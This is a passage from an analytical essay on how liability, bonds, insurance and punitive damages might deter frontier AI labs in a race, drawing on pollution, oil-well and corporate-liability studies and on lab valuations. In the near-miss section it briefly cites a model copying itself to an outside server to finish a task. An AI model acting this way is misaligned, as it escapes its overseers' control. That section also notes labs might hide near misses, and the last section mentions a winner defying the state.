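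The hidden device reports suggest that disclosure can strengthen liability. Lawyers brought more cases when they could see what had gone wrong, even though the law was the same for both kinds of report. The new state reporting laws could likewise raise labs' expected liability without changing the rules on damages, if victims and their lawyers can read enough of what labs disclose.

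## What firms do when they could not pay for the harm

The device companies in the last section were mostly large enough to pay the claims against them. Judgment-proof firms, which could not pay such claims in full, have less reason to be careful and may also attract dangerous work that richer firms would rather not do themselves.

In 1973, the American company Allied Chemical contracted out its production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small firm owned and run by two former Allied employees. Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, and fumes sometimes stopped traffic nearby. Regulators fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but by then the firm was worth $32, and it never paid. Alberini and Austin recount the case in *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (1999) and ask how common such arrangements are.

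### Small firms and hazardous work

Some workplace hazards cause disease only many years after exposure. By the time the workers sue, a small company that exposed them may no longer exist. A large company can therefore avoid damages by leaving the hazardous step to a small supplier, a practice economists call vertical divestiture.

In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) used a regression to compare the entry of small firms into American industries with more and less exposure to such hazards between 1967 and 1980. In a book chapter on the same work, they link the changes in liability rules of the early 1970s to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors. Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, found that firms facing this kind of liability were less likely to keep all stages of production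 in-house, and that small firms' production in the industry grew.

These results fit the Kepone story, but a large firm might hand over hazardous work to avoid regulatory costs as well as liability. Alberini and Austin mention that federal safety rules require larger companies to prepare formal emergency plans for dangerous chemicals and exempt smaller ones. The entry figures don't show whether the work became more dangerous after it moved.

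Alberini and Austin measured harm directly, using injuries from chemical spills in each state from 1987 to 1995. States have their own versions of the federal Superfund law, which makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. In 1987, 27 states held polluters strictly liable under these laws, and 40 did by 1995. The other states required proof of negligence.

Alberini and Austin estimated that strict liability roughly halved injuries, after modelling states' choice to adopt it. They had to account for that choice because states with a history of serious spills were more likely to adopt strict liability. Without this adjustment, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as similar states without it. Among the states that had adopted it, injuries fell by about 10% every five years.

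The effect of firm size also differed between the two kinds of state:

| | 1% more small plants | 1% more large plants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability states | 1.24% more injuries | No clear change |
| Negligence states | No clear change | 1.73% more injuries |

Under negligence, large plants probably cause more injuries because they handle more chemicals. Under strict liability, injuries are instead associated with small plants (those with fewer than 20 employees), as one would expect if large firms had passed their riskiest work to small ones or if small firms had less to fear from a lawsuit.

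The table is weaker evidence than the overall fall in injuries. Alberini and Austin had no data on what firms owned, so they used the number of employees as a substitute. They also had to drop some variables for the model to produce an answer, and couldn't fully correct its margins of error. Their earlier paper, *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (1998), found that small firms caused a disproportionate share of spills under strict liability for some chemicals but not for others.

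The published version, Alberini and Austin (2002), keeps both main results but qualifies Ringleb and Wiggins. Small firms were associated with more releases in strict liability states, but they had not necessarily become more numerous there. Existing small firms may instead have taken on riskier work. Either way, strict liability reduced releases overall, so the firms that could escape liability did not cancel out its effect on the rest.

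### Texas oil producers who had to post a bond

An oil well can pollute groundwater if its owner abandons it unplugged. Many small producers in Texas used to do this and go out of business, leaving the state to plug these "orphan" wells. Texas had required some producers to post bonds since 1991, and a 2001 law extended the requirement to all of them. A producer with up to ten wells had to provide $25,000 as cash, a letter of credit or an insurer's bond, according to McFarland's *RRC Sunset Review Part III*. For the smallest fifth of producers, that was about a year's revenue or more.

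*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) measures the effects of Texas's bond requirement, which applied to each producer from its next annual licence renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state assigned the renewal months, so Boomhower could compare producers that already had to post a bond with similar ones that did not yet have to.

The rule raised the share of producers leaving the industry in a year by 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10%. Nearly all the additional producers that left were small. The table shows Boomhower's estimates of the share that left each year, with years running from March to February.

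| Size of producer | Year before | Year the rule took effect | Year after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The same jump did not occur in neighbouring Louisiana, which had no such rule. Comparing the two states gives an estimated effect on departures of 7.5 percentage points.

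Output among the smallest four-fifths of producers fell by about 5% once the rule applied to them. Most of this production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. In the year the rule took effect, 12.8% of the best leases held by the smallest three-fifths of producers were transferred, compared with 3.9% in the surrounding years. Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower notes that its social cost may have exceeded its benefit.

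The damage fell much more than the output:

- Producers that left the industry had been abandoning about 16 wells a month in total. After the rule took full effect, they abandoned about three. Measured per lease, the fall was 65%.
- Violations of water protection rules fell by 25%, and by 33% among the smallest four-fifths of producers.
- Well blowouts fell by 69%, or by 51% in the comparison with Louisiana.

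The orphan wells are the best evidence that the bonds changed behaviour, because Boomhower could match them to the producers that left them. He could not reliably match blowouts to producers, so the blowout figure covers the whole state. It also starts in June 2001, when the law passed, although no producer had to comply until March 2002.

A cash bond works like a deposit on a rented flat: the producer gets it back after plugging its wells. Suppose plugging a well costs $15,000. A producer with one well would spend $15,000 to recover a $25,000 bond, so it plugs the well. A producer with ten wells under the same bond would have to spend $150,000 to recover the $25,000, so it does better by leaving the wells unplugged and losing the bond.

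The deposit alone would therefore not deter many producers with several wells. Insurers add pressure by basing a driller's premium on its safety record and its ability to pay for environmental costs, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study. A careless producer pays more each year or may fail to find cover, even if its bond is much smaller than the damage it could do. Boomhower's results don't separate the effect of this screening from that of the deposit, but screening is consistent with small producers leaving and their better wells passing to others.

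The bonds did not raise enough money to clean up the wells that producers still abandoned. The campaign group Environment Texas reports in *A Cleaner Path for Oil in Texas* (2020) that bonds from bankrupt companies covered less than 16% of what the state spent plugging wells in the 2015 fiscal year. So a bond can prevent a good deal of harm even if it pays for little of the harm that remains.

Larger bonds would cover more of the cost but might exclude careful firms that are short of cash. On federal land, the minimum is now $150,000 for a single lease or $500,000 for all of an operator's wells in one state, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026). Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Fights Biden Rule Some Say Tries To Price Out Oil* (2025) reports that M&K Oil, a family firm in Wyoming, tried several times to buy a bond from an insurer and failed. It had to put up the full amount in cash,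 which can drain money needed for daily operations. Emerick (2025), in *Rebuttal Testimony of Douglas Emerick*, also doubted that private insurers could supply the bonds that campaigners had proposed for New Mexico. If insurers won't sell bonds at all, only firms with enough cash can meet the requirement, however safely they work.

### Parent companies after Bestfoods

A large company can also limit what it would have to pay by putting dangerous work in a subsidiary. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) studies what happened when American parent companies gained more of this protection.

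Superfund cleanups cost $43 million on average, which can be more than a subsidiary is worth. Before 1998, federal courts disagreed about when its parent had to pay the rest. For about half of plants, courts could hold the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or, in some places, had the power to control it. For the others, they used the much narrower test of ordinary company law, which usually requires some abuse of the corporate form. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests. A parent could still be liable if it operated the polluting plant itself, but not for appointing the subsidiary's directors or approving its budget.

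Akey and Appel compared plants in the areas where parent companies gained protection with plants in areas where the law hardly changed. Their data cover 1994 to 2003 and include 6,953 parents, with an average of 2.8 plants each. They could also compare plants with the same parent, which rules out differences between parents as an explanation.

In the five years after the ruling, plants with newly protected parent companies released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground. The increase was about 17% for plants with publicly traded parents. Plants without a parent company showed no increase, so a general change in local attitudes or economic conditions is unlikely to be the cause.

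Production and employment hardly changed, so the extra pollution did not come from making more goods. The plants became 15% to 17% less likely to modify their production processes to reduce pollution, though they kept up cheaper measures such as better maintenance schedules and record-keeping. Subsidiaries also became about a percentage point more likely to have a high-risk credit score, up from an average of 4.3%, but Akey and Appel could not detect a rise in closures.

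The changes occurred mainly where a parent's protection was most valuable. Subsidiaries that were slow to pay their bills accounted for the increase in pollution. The effect was about three times as large when the parent was relatively close to financial distress. It was strong at firms where executives' pay rose with the volatility of the share price, as the value of stock options does, and absent at other firms. Akey and Appel advise caution about these comparisons because the plants also differed in other ways.

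Akey and Appel's statistical method raises doubts about the size of the main effect. They measure pollution as the logarithm of one plus the pounds released, because nearly 85% of their entries are zero and zero has no logarithm. *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance* (Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw, 2022) shows that this common method gives estimates that have no natural interpretation and can have the wrong sign. According to the teaching page *Poisson Regression*, three of six published results changed sign when Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw re-estimated them with a more suitable method.

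If two plants each release an extra 1,000 pounds, one starting from zero and the other from 10,000, the first increase counts more than 70 times as much as the second (a calculation that is not in either paper). The 5% to 9% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the change in total pounds. The direction of the change is better supported, because Akey and Appel got similar results when they added 1,000 instead of one, and when they used only plants already polluting the ground before the ruling. The fall in pollution control doesn't depend on the logarithm, since they recorded only whether a plant took a measure.

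More pollution also doesn't prove that society lost overall. Akey and Appel acknowledge that their setting doesn't allow them to rigorously compare the costs and benefits of limited liability.

Companies can also try to escape liability after they have done the damage. *Environmental Spinoffs* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) describes how some have used spin-offs and bankruptcy to do this. Outsiders may find it hard to tell how large the liabilities are. One estimate cited in the article puts the average cleanup liability between 1% and 22% of a company's stock market value, depending on the assumptions.

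### Which pattern fits frontier AI

Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, so a firm like Life Sciences could not win the race. But even a rich lab can be judgment-proof. The lab in Ramakrishnan's example could pay for only 2.5% of the harm it might cause.

The large but thinly protected companies in Akey and Appel's study therefore resemble frontier labs more closely than the small firms that Ringleb and Wiggins studied do. A heavily indebted lab is like the parent companies close to financial distress. It needs money now to stay in the race, while safety spending would mostly protect it from damages it might never be able to pay. The plants cut back on changes to their production processes but kept up their record-keeping. A lab under pressure might likewise keep its safety paperwork while giving less computing power to safety research.

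The comparison with polluters is even closer when the AI lab is a subsidiary. Before the Bestfoods ruling, Superfund law was unusually strict with parent companies in much of the country. An AI company whose lab is a separate subsidiary would normally already have the protection that the ruling gave those parents, unless the parent's own staff ran the dangerous work or a court found that it had abused the corporate form.

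It is harder to judge how much new entrants stand to lose. A lab with wealthy investors may own billions of dollars' worth of chips, but the investors usually risk only what they put in. If the lab has no established business to protect, it also has less to lose from a disaster than an older company with the same assets.

We can't assume that the Bestfoods effect would be the same size in AI. The plants released waste as a routine part of production, whereas the worst AI disasters would be rare and much larger. Polluting more only saved the plants money, while a lab that cuts back on safety may also improve its chance of winning the prize.

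Share prices give a rough estimate of the protection's value. In the days after the Supreme Court heard the case, parents with the most plants in the affected areas gained about 0.8% to 1.5% in value relative to other parents. They made no further gain when the court announced its decision, so the estimate is uncertain. If it is about right, a change in liability worth roughly 1% of a company's value was enough to affect pollution. In the race models, an expected liability of 1% of the prize changes very little, because the gain from going faster is much larger than the savings from skipping pollution control.

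The small-firm pattern is more relevant to companies that use frontier models than to those that train them. A start-up needs little money to build a risky service on someone else's model. If large AI companies became liable for such services, they might leave the riskiest ones to start-ups that could never pay for the harm, much as Allied left Kepone production to Life Sciences. Alberini and Austin's results suggest that liability could still reduce total harm while small firms caused a larger share of what remained.

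The Texas bonds are encouraging as a remedy, but AI may lack several of the conditions that helped them work. Insurers could judge drillers by their past records, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Texas also had larger, safer producers ready to take over the wells of those that left. If a lab had to leave the race because it couldn't post a bond, its chips and researchers would probably go to the remaining labs. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, dividing the same resources among fewer firms makes the race safer, but that benefit could disappear if the lab that left was more careful than the ones that stayed.

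A bond also can't correct a low chance of being held liable. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales used internal documents to study pollution by DuPont that eventually cost the company around a billion dollars. They conclude that polluting was rational for the company, given the odds of getting caught, even if preventing the pollution would have cost less than the harm to people's health. DuPont was rich enough to pay, and forcing it to post money in advance would not have changed those odds.

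## Damage awards compared with the value of winning

Pollution eventually cost DuPont a billion dollars, which is less than 0.1% of the current market value of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Even the largest damages companies have ever paid seem small compared with what investors expect the leading AI developers to earn.

### What the leading developers are worth

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after selling shares at $83 each. The shares reached $115.10 that day, then fell to $76.42 within four trading sessions. *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value* (Duprey, 2026) estimates the loss at about $484 billion. The shares recovered to close at a record $121.04 on December 3, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic上演大反转* (快科技, 2026). At that price, the 13.37 billion shares that Duprey counts are worth about $1.6 trillion.

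*Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with $1.5 trillion valuation* (Associated Press, 2026) gives a higher value at the $83 offering price. That value implies about 18 billion shares, probably because it includes options and other rights to future shares. With that many shares, the company would now be worth $2.2 trillion, but the calculations below use $1.6 trillion.

Hardly any of this value comes from present profits. Anthropic's revenue over the latest 12 months was $35.3 billion, and Duprey puts its operating loss at 11.6% of revenue. Investors are paying about 46 times revenue because they expect the company to grow enormously. The S-1 prospectus Anthropic filed in October also showed an $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of the year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that most of this loss was an accounting effect, because the company's rising value increased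 what it owed on paper to holders of its notes.

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Commitments that large give the company a strong reason to keep its sales from falling.

OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, according to The News International's *OpenAI unveils l fourth-quarter internal revenue targets* (2026). It is trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, both lower than it had earlier planned, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* (2026).

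These values are unstable. Shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips the labs use, fell 47.5% between October 6 and November 20 (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). A $50 billion award for the same harm under the same law would have been 4.9% of Anthropic's value on November 24 and 3.1% nine days later.

### What first place adds

In the race models, the prize is the difference between a developer's value if it wins and its value if it loses. This is not the developer's whole value, because a lab that finishes second may keep valuable customers, chips and staff. But today's share price already reflects the chance of losing, so the winner would be worth more than $1.6 trillion.

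If investors give Anthropic an even chance of winning, its present value is the average of what it would be worth as a winner and as a loser. The table shows the prize for three guesses about the loser's value.

| Value if it loses | Value if it wins | What first place adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $3.2 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
| $0.8 trillion | $2.4 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
| $1.25 trillion | $1.95 trillion | $0.7 trillion |

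The first row shows a pure winner-take-all race. The prize in the middle row happens to equal Anthropic's present value, which makes that row a convenient benchmark. In the last row, the loser is worth as much as OpenAI now hopes to be worth.

So far the market looks closest to the last row, because the lead keeps changing and the runner-up stays rich. In June 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had passed OpenAI's valuation for the first time. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead but noted that its lead could be brief, particularly with Google planning to raise $80 billion. Mowshowitz describes a rough third quarter for Anthropic, when OpenAI's competing model impressed him. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026)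 describes OpenAI's subsequent slowdown, which followed its November model.

That episode gives another rough measure of what leading is worth. OpenAI's annual revenue is about $12 billion, or nearly 20%, below its own target. If investors valued the missing revenue at the same 25 times revenue as the rest, one weak launch would have reduced the company's value by about $300 billion. Some of the shortfall probably has other causes, and a good launch next year could reverse it.

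The prize may become more concentrated later. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's central plan is to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. If the first lab to succeed pulls permanently ahead, the first row could be right even though today's customers switch freely. Market evidence can't settle this because no lab has reached that point yet.

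### The largest payments on record

The table lists some of the largest sums that companies have paid or agreed to pay for harm. The last column compares each payment with the company's stock market value shortly before the scandal or settlement (for Anthropic, with its private valuation). These ratios are approximate.

| Payer and case | Amount | Period of payment | Share of payer's value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
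| Tobacco companies, settlement with 46 US states (1998) | At least $206 billion | First 25 years, then indefinitely | About 80% for Philip Morris |
| BP, Deepwater Horizon oil spill (2010) | About $65 billion, including clean-up | 2010 to the early 2030s | About 35% |
| Volkswagen, cheating on diesel emissions tests (2015) | More than €30 billion | Mostly 2015 to 2020 | About 40% |
| Three drug distributors, opioids (2021) | Up to $21 billion | 18 years | About 30% |
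| Johnson & Johnson, opioids (2021) | Up to $5 billion | Up to nine years | About 1% |
| Anthropic, pirated books (2025) | $1.5 billion | About two years | 0.8% |

The Philip Morris figure is based on the assumption that the company pays half the total, in line with its share of the cigarette market at the time. Payments spread over decades also cost less than their face value. At an interest rate of 5%, $206 billion paid evenly over 25 years is worth about $116 billion at the start, and the distributors' $21 billion is worth about $14 billion.

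The tobacco companies raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack when they settled, so smokers paid a large part of the cost. States also passed laws that made cigarette makers outside the settlement put money aside for future claims, which stopped them from undercutting the companies inside it. The settlement therefore worked like a tax on the whole industry. It reduced smoking by raising prices, but it gave no manufacturer much reason to fear falling behind the others. An AI liability rule that applied equally to every lab could also raise prices and leave the race much as it was.

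If Anthropic had to pay damages as large relative to its value as BP's were, it would owe about $550 billion. That is more than twice the tobacco settlements, including the roughly $40 billion that four other states won separately. No court has awarded anything close to this, but none of the companies in the table caused the kind of catastrophe that race models consider.

### Suits against AI developers

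Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement paid authors about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books that it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled that training a model on books was fair use but that building a library from pirated copies was not. Copyright law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, which would have totalled about $72 billion, or about 40% of Anthropic's $183 billion valuation at the time. A lab can therefore face a serious threat from a lawsuit and still settle it for about a fiftieth of the maximum damages.

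Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement equaled 0.8% of the company's market value at the time. That value has grown ninefold in the 15 months since, so the settlement now equals only 0.1% of it.

Music publishers have brought two more suits against Anthropic. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*, the first, filed in 2023, covered around 500 works, and the publishers believe the second is among the largest copyright cases of its kind in the United States. The second covers more than 20,000 songs, so at $150,000 per song the publishers could win at most about $3 billion, or 0.2% of Anthropic's value.

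Copyright cases are a poor guide to damages for accidents, because an author can receive a fixed sum per work without proving a financial loss. Injury claims are closer to the harms in the race models. Besides the suit by the teenager's estate, OpenAI faced seven suits filed in California in November 2025 by people who blamed ChatGPT for suicides or delusions. If a thousand such plaintiffs each won $10 million, the total would be $10 billion, only 0.8% of the valuation OpenAI is seeking.

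Anthropic's legal exposure also includes promises to its customers to cover some losses without any upper limit, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The cost of these promises is hard to estimate because it depends on what customers do with the models. The company has also received a demand for information from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

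### What insurers will cover

Anthropic told investors that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that the harm from a catastrophe might exceed what any single insurer, or perhaps the whole industry, could cover (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies have a legal reason to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, and Anthropic's list runs to about 94 pages. But the insurance warning is consistent with the authors' settlement, which Sellers notes insurance didn't fully cover.

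The insurance available is very small compared with the value of winning. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, about 0.02% of the valuation it now seeks. Insurers have also started to exclude AI from ordinary policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard insurance contracts, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability cover. If an insurer adds such a clause, its business customers must pay for the harm themselves when, for example, a chatbot gives harmful advice.

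Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, regards this retreat as a problem for adoption and proposes four policies to build up an AI insurance market. The effect on safety is less clear. A lab that must pay a moderate claim itself has more reason to prevent the accident than one whose insurer would pay regardless of how careful it was. But without insurers, nobody charges a careless lab a higher premium before an accident, and such premiums were probably part of why the Texas oil bonds worked.

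### How likely an award must be to matter

With $1.6 trillion at stake, each percentage point in the chance of winning is worth $16 billion. The next table considers awards of three sizes. Its last three columns show how much an action must change the lab's probability of having to pay before the award affects the decision. These illustrative calculations combine the probability of harm with the probability of being held liable.

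| Award | Liability ratio | To justify a safety measure costing $10 million | To cancel a 1-point gain in the chance of winning | To cancel a 5-point gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | 0.0006 | 1 point | Not possible | Not possible |
| $50 billion | 0.03 | 0.02 points | 32 points | Not possible |
| $1 trillion | 0.6 | 0.001 points | 1.6 points | 8 points |

Even if a lab were certain to pay, a $1 billion award would offset a gain of only 0.06 percentage points in its chance of winning. A $50 billion award could deter a minor shortcut, but only if the shortcut made an accident much more likely. A $1 trillion award could deter larger shortcuts at realistic probabilities, if the lab could pay it.

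The choice of prize matters less than one might expect. If first place adds only $0.7 trillion, a $50 billion award cancels a one-point gain in the chance of winning when the shortcut raises the probability of paying by 14 percentage points, compared with 32 for the larger prize. A $1 billion award still wouldn't cancel that gain, even if payment were certain.

Small awards look much more useful when safety takes money but no time. A filter that cost $10 million and cut the chance of a $1 billion judgment by more than one percentage point would pay for itself. Waiting is far more expensive. By the earlier estimate, a month's delay lowers the chance of winning by about two percentage points for a lab with a three-month lead, which costs it $32 billion, or roughly $1 billion a day. Moderate liability can therefore lead a lab to take inexpensive precautions without persuading it to wait.

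Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a severe incident could bring liability, regulatory costs and a loss of trust. It also warns that delaying or withholding a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

### The constitutional limit on punitive damages

Punitive damages could in principle close the gap, but the US Constitution limits them. The leading case, *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), began with a fatal car crash in Utah. The insurer State Farm refused to settle the claims against its customer, Curtis Campbell, for his policy limit of $50,000. A jury then found him liable for $185,849, and State Farm at first refused to pay the excess. Campbell and his wife sued the company, and the Utah courts awarded them $1 million in compensation and $145 million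 in punitive damages.

The Supreme Court struck down the punitive award as a violation of due process. It declined to set an exact limit, but it wrote that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid. Where the compensation is substantial, it thought punitive damages of about the same amount might be the most a court could add.

The damages multiplier includes compensation, so a multiplier of 10 means nine dollars of punitive damages for each dollar of compensation, and a multiplier of 2 means one dollar. The table converts the multipliers found earlier into ratios of punitive damages to compensation.

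| Example | Damages multiplier | Punitive damages per $1 of compensation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patent race, victims are customers | 61 | $60 |
| Patent race, victims are bystanders | 37 | $36 |
| Gan's model, 75% risk | 11 | $10 |
| Gan's model, 25% risk | 2.3 | $1.30 |

Both patent-race figures are far above the ten-to-one limit. Gan's first figure is just over it, and only the last is clearly below it, though even that one could be excessive for a very large award.

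The constitutional limit matters most for harms that a lab could afford to pay for. If an accident did $1 billion of harm, a multiplier of 61 would require an award of $61 billion. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, so it could have paid. But a court would probably have to limit the award to $10 billion, and perhaps to $2 billion. If the harm were $1 trillion, the limit would hardly matter, because no lab could pay even the compensation in cash.

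The Court also said in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who are not part of the lawsuit. This poses a problem for a multiplier that depends on the profits rivals lose. A legislature would have more freedom with a fine or a tax, although the Constitution also prohibits excessive fines.

### Charging for near misses

Weil's proposal is to charge for a possible catastrophe when a near miss occurs. Suppose that deploying a system carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that would do $20 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion. To make the lab count all of it, a court must divide this sum by the probability of a near miss. (The figures are illustrative and not Weil's.)

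| Near misses per catastrophe | Probability of a near miss | Punitive damages for each near miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1% | $2 trillion |
| 100 | 1% | $200 billion |
| 1,000 | 10% | $20 billion |

In the middle case, a lab would owe $200 billion for a near miss that did $50 million of actual harm, or 4,000 times the compensation. A punitive award of nine times the compensation would be only $450 million. The lab would then expect to pay $4.5 million for a risk valued at $2 billion, or about 0.2% of what Weil's approach requires.

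A court could reach a much larger sum if it compared the punitive damages with the harm that might have happened. The Supreme Court has sometimes accepted this comparison. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. If a near miss had a 1% chance of becoming the $20 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm was $200 billion, and punitive damages of $200 billion would not exceed it. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* the Court explained that the potential harm must be to the plaintiff. Almost everyone a catastrophe would hurt is not a party to the lawsuit, so the legal basis for Weil's larger awards is uncertain.

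Another objection is that labs would suppress the warning incidents without reducing the danger. A lab might hide a near miss, or train a model to avoid the small, visible mistakes that lead to lawsuits but not the rare, catastrophic ones. In the example, a patch that prevented nine out of ten near misses would cut the lab's expected payments from $2 billion to $200 million and deprive the public of most of its warnings, even if the chance of catastrophe stayed the same.

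In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues that courts should concentrate punitive damages on accidents where the steps that would have prevented the small harm would also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Unlike a case where a chatbot gave one customer bad medical advice, a case where a model copied itself to an outside server to finish a task would be a good candidate, because the lab would have to fix the behaviour that makes a catastrophe possible.

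The proposal deals with superficial patches better than with concealment. Courts could raise damages to account for incidents that labs hide, but doubling a $200 billion award also doubles what a lab gains by hiding the next incident. The proposal therefore seems to need mandatory reporting or outside evaluators, and a judge who can tell which accidents reveal a deeper fault.

Even if all this worked, the charge would only equal the expected harm. A shortcut that doubled the risk of catastrophe would add $2 billion to the lab's expected payments. With a prize of $1.6 trillion, that would offset only a 0.125 percentage point increase in the lab's chance of winning.

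### How ordinary lawsuits could matter more

The sums above count only the money that lawsuits transfer, but lawsuits can also expose evidence. Plaintiffs can use discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, to obtain a lab's internal messages and test results. In a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, a court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with users' identities removed. The tobacco cases made millions of internal documents public, and later plaintiffs used them. If one injured user proves that a lab ignored its own safety team, thousands of others can rely on the same evidence, so a small case can make liability more likely in much larger ones.

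A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop. If an injunction delayed a leading lab by a month, the delay would cost $32 billion at the estimated $1 billion a day, over 20 times the authors' settlement. The threat of an injunction resembles disqualification, which deterred cheating in the contest models far better than a modest fine. But judges are usually reluctant to halt a whole business, and most plaintiffs ask for something narrower. The teenager's family wanted age checks and parental controls on ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after they sued, long before any verdict, although public criticism may have mattered as much as the suit. Such features may protect users without slowing work on the next model.

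Customers' insurance can also expose a lab to liability. A hospital whose policy excludes AI may refuse to use a model, or demand that the developer promise to cover its losses. Anthropic has faced similar pressure in a dispute unrelated to accidents. After the company refused to allow some military uses, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, and Nolan reports that Anthropic warned that customers might delay purchases or ask for extra contractual protection. Sellers reports that insurance for the company's directors and officers is becoming more expensive. That cost may influence the people who decide when to release a model more than a claim against the company would.

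Investors may react before a court rules. BP lost about $100 billion in market value in the two months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, more than the spill eventually cost it. For a lab that has to keep raising money, such a fall would immediately reduce how much it could raise by selling shares. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares in its public offering, so a lawsuit that lowered the price by 2% would have reduced the money raised by about $1.9 billion, more than the authors' settlement.

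It is hard to tell how often this happens, because investors in AI companies react to so many other things. Anthropic lost $484 billion in market value in its first four days of trading, more than 300 times its settlement with authors, and Duprey attributes the fall to interest rates, the supply of shares and doubts about future profits. An ordinary lawsuit could affect a lab's financing most if it revealed a danger investors had not known about, or threatened to stop the company from selling its best model.

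## Collecting a judgment from a developer that has won

While a lab is still in the race, it needs investors, customers and the protection of the law, so courts can put pressure on it. If it expects to need none of these after winning, it may not worry much about damages. How well liability deters a lab therefore depends partly on whether the lab thinks anyone could make it pay.

### Three kinds of winner

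In the extreme case, the winner has a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as a lead "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sytsma 2026, *Decisive Economic Advantage*). A winner with a much smaller lead could still be hard to sue.

The table compares three winners whose systems each have a 1% chance of causing an accident for which a court would award $1 trillion. The figures are illustrative and do not come from the cited papers.

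| The winner | What it would pay after an accident | Expected liability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is very rich and obeys the law | $1 trillion | $10 billion |
| Can defeat the claim by spending $20 billion on lawyers and political influence | $20 billion | $200 million |
| Can defy the state | Nothing | 0 |

Winning makes the first lab easier to deter, unless the accident destroys the prize. If the lab had only $100 billion before it won, its expected liability was at most $1 billion. Once it is worth $1.6 trillion, it could sell shares to pay a judgment, or the accident's victims could take over the company in bankruptcy.

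Liability for past harm may even speed up the race if winning would let a lab defy the state. Suppose a lab faces $200 billion in claims from an earlier accident, which it could pay but would escape by winning decisively. The accident then increases the lab's gain from winning by $200 billion.

### When fighting a claim is cheaper than paying it

*The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) models the second kind of winner. The paper seeks to explain why the United States turned from lawsuits to regulation between 1887 and 1917, as companies grew much larger. In its model, a firm can "subvert" justice at a cost of X. Subversion includes bribery, intimidation, and legal tactics such as delay. If the damages are larger than X, the firm pays X to avoid them.

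Suppose a precaution costs a lab $1 billion and cuts the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. Suppose also that if the lab skipped it, an inspector would notice half the time. The paper's formulas give the smallest penalty that makes the precaution worthwhile for the lab under each of three rules.

| Rule | When the lab pays | Penalty needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability | After any accident | $100 billion |
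| Negligence | After an accident, if it skipped the precaution | $50 billion |
| Inspection | Whenever an inspector finds that it skipped the precaution | $2 billion |

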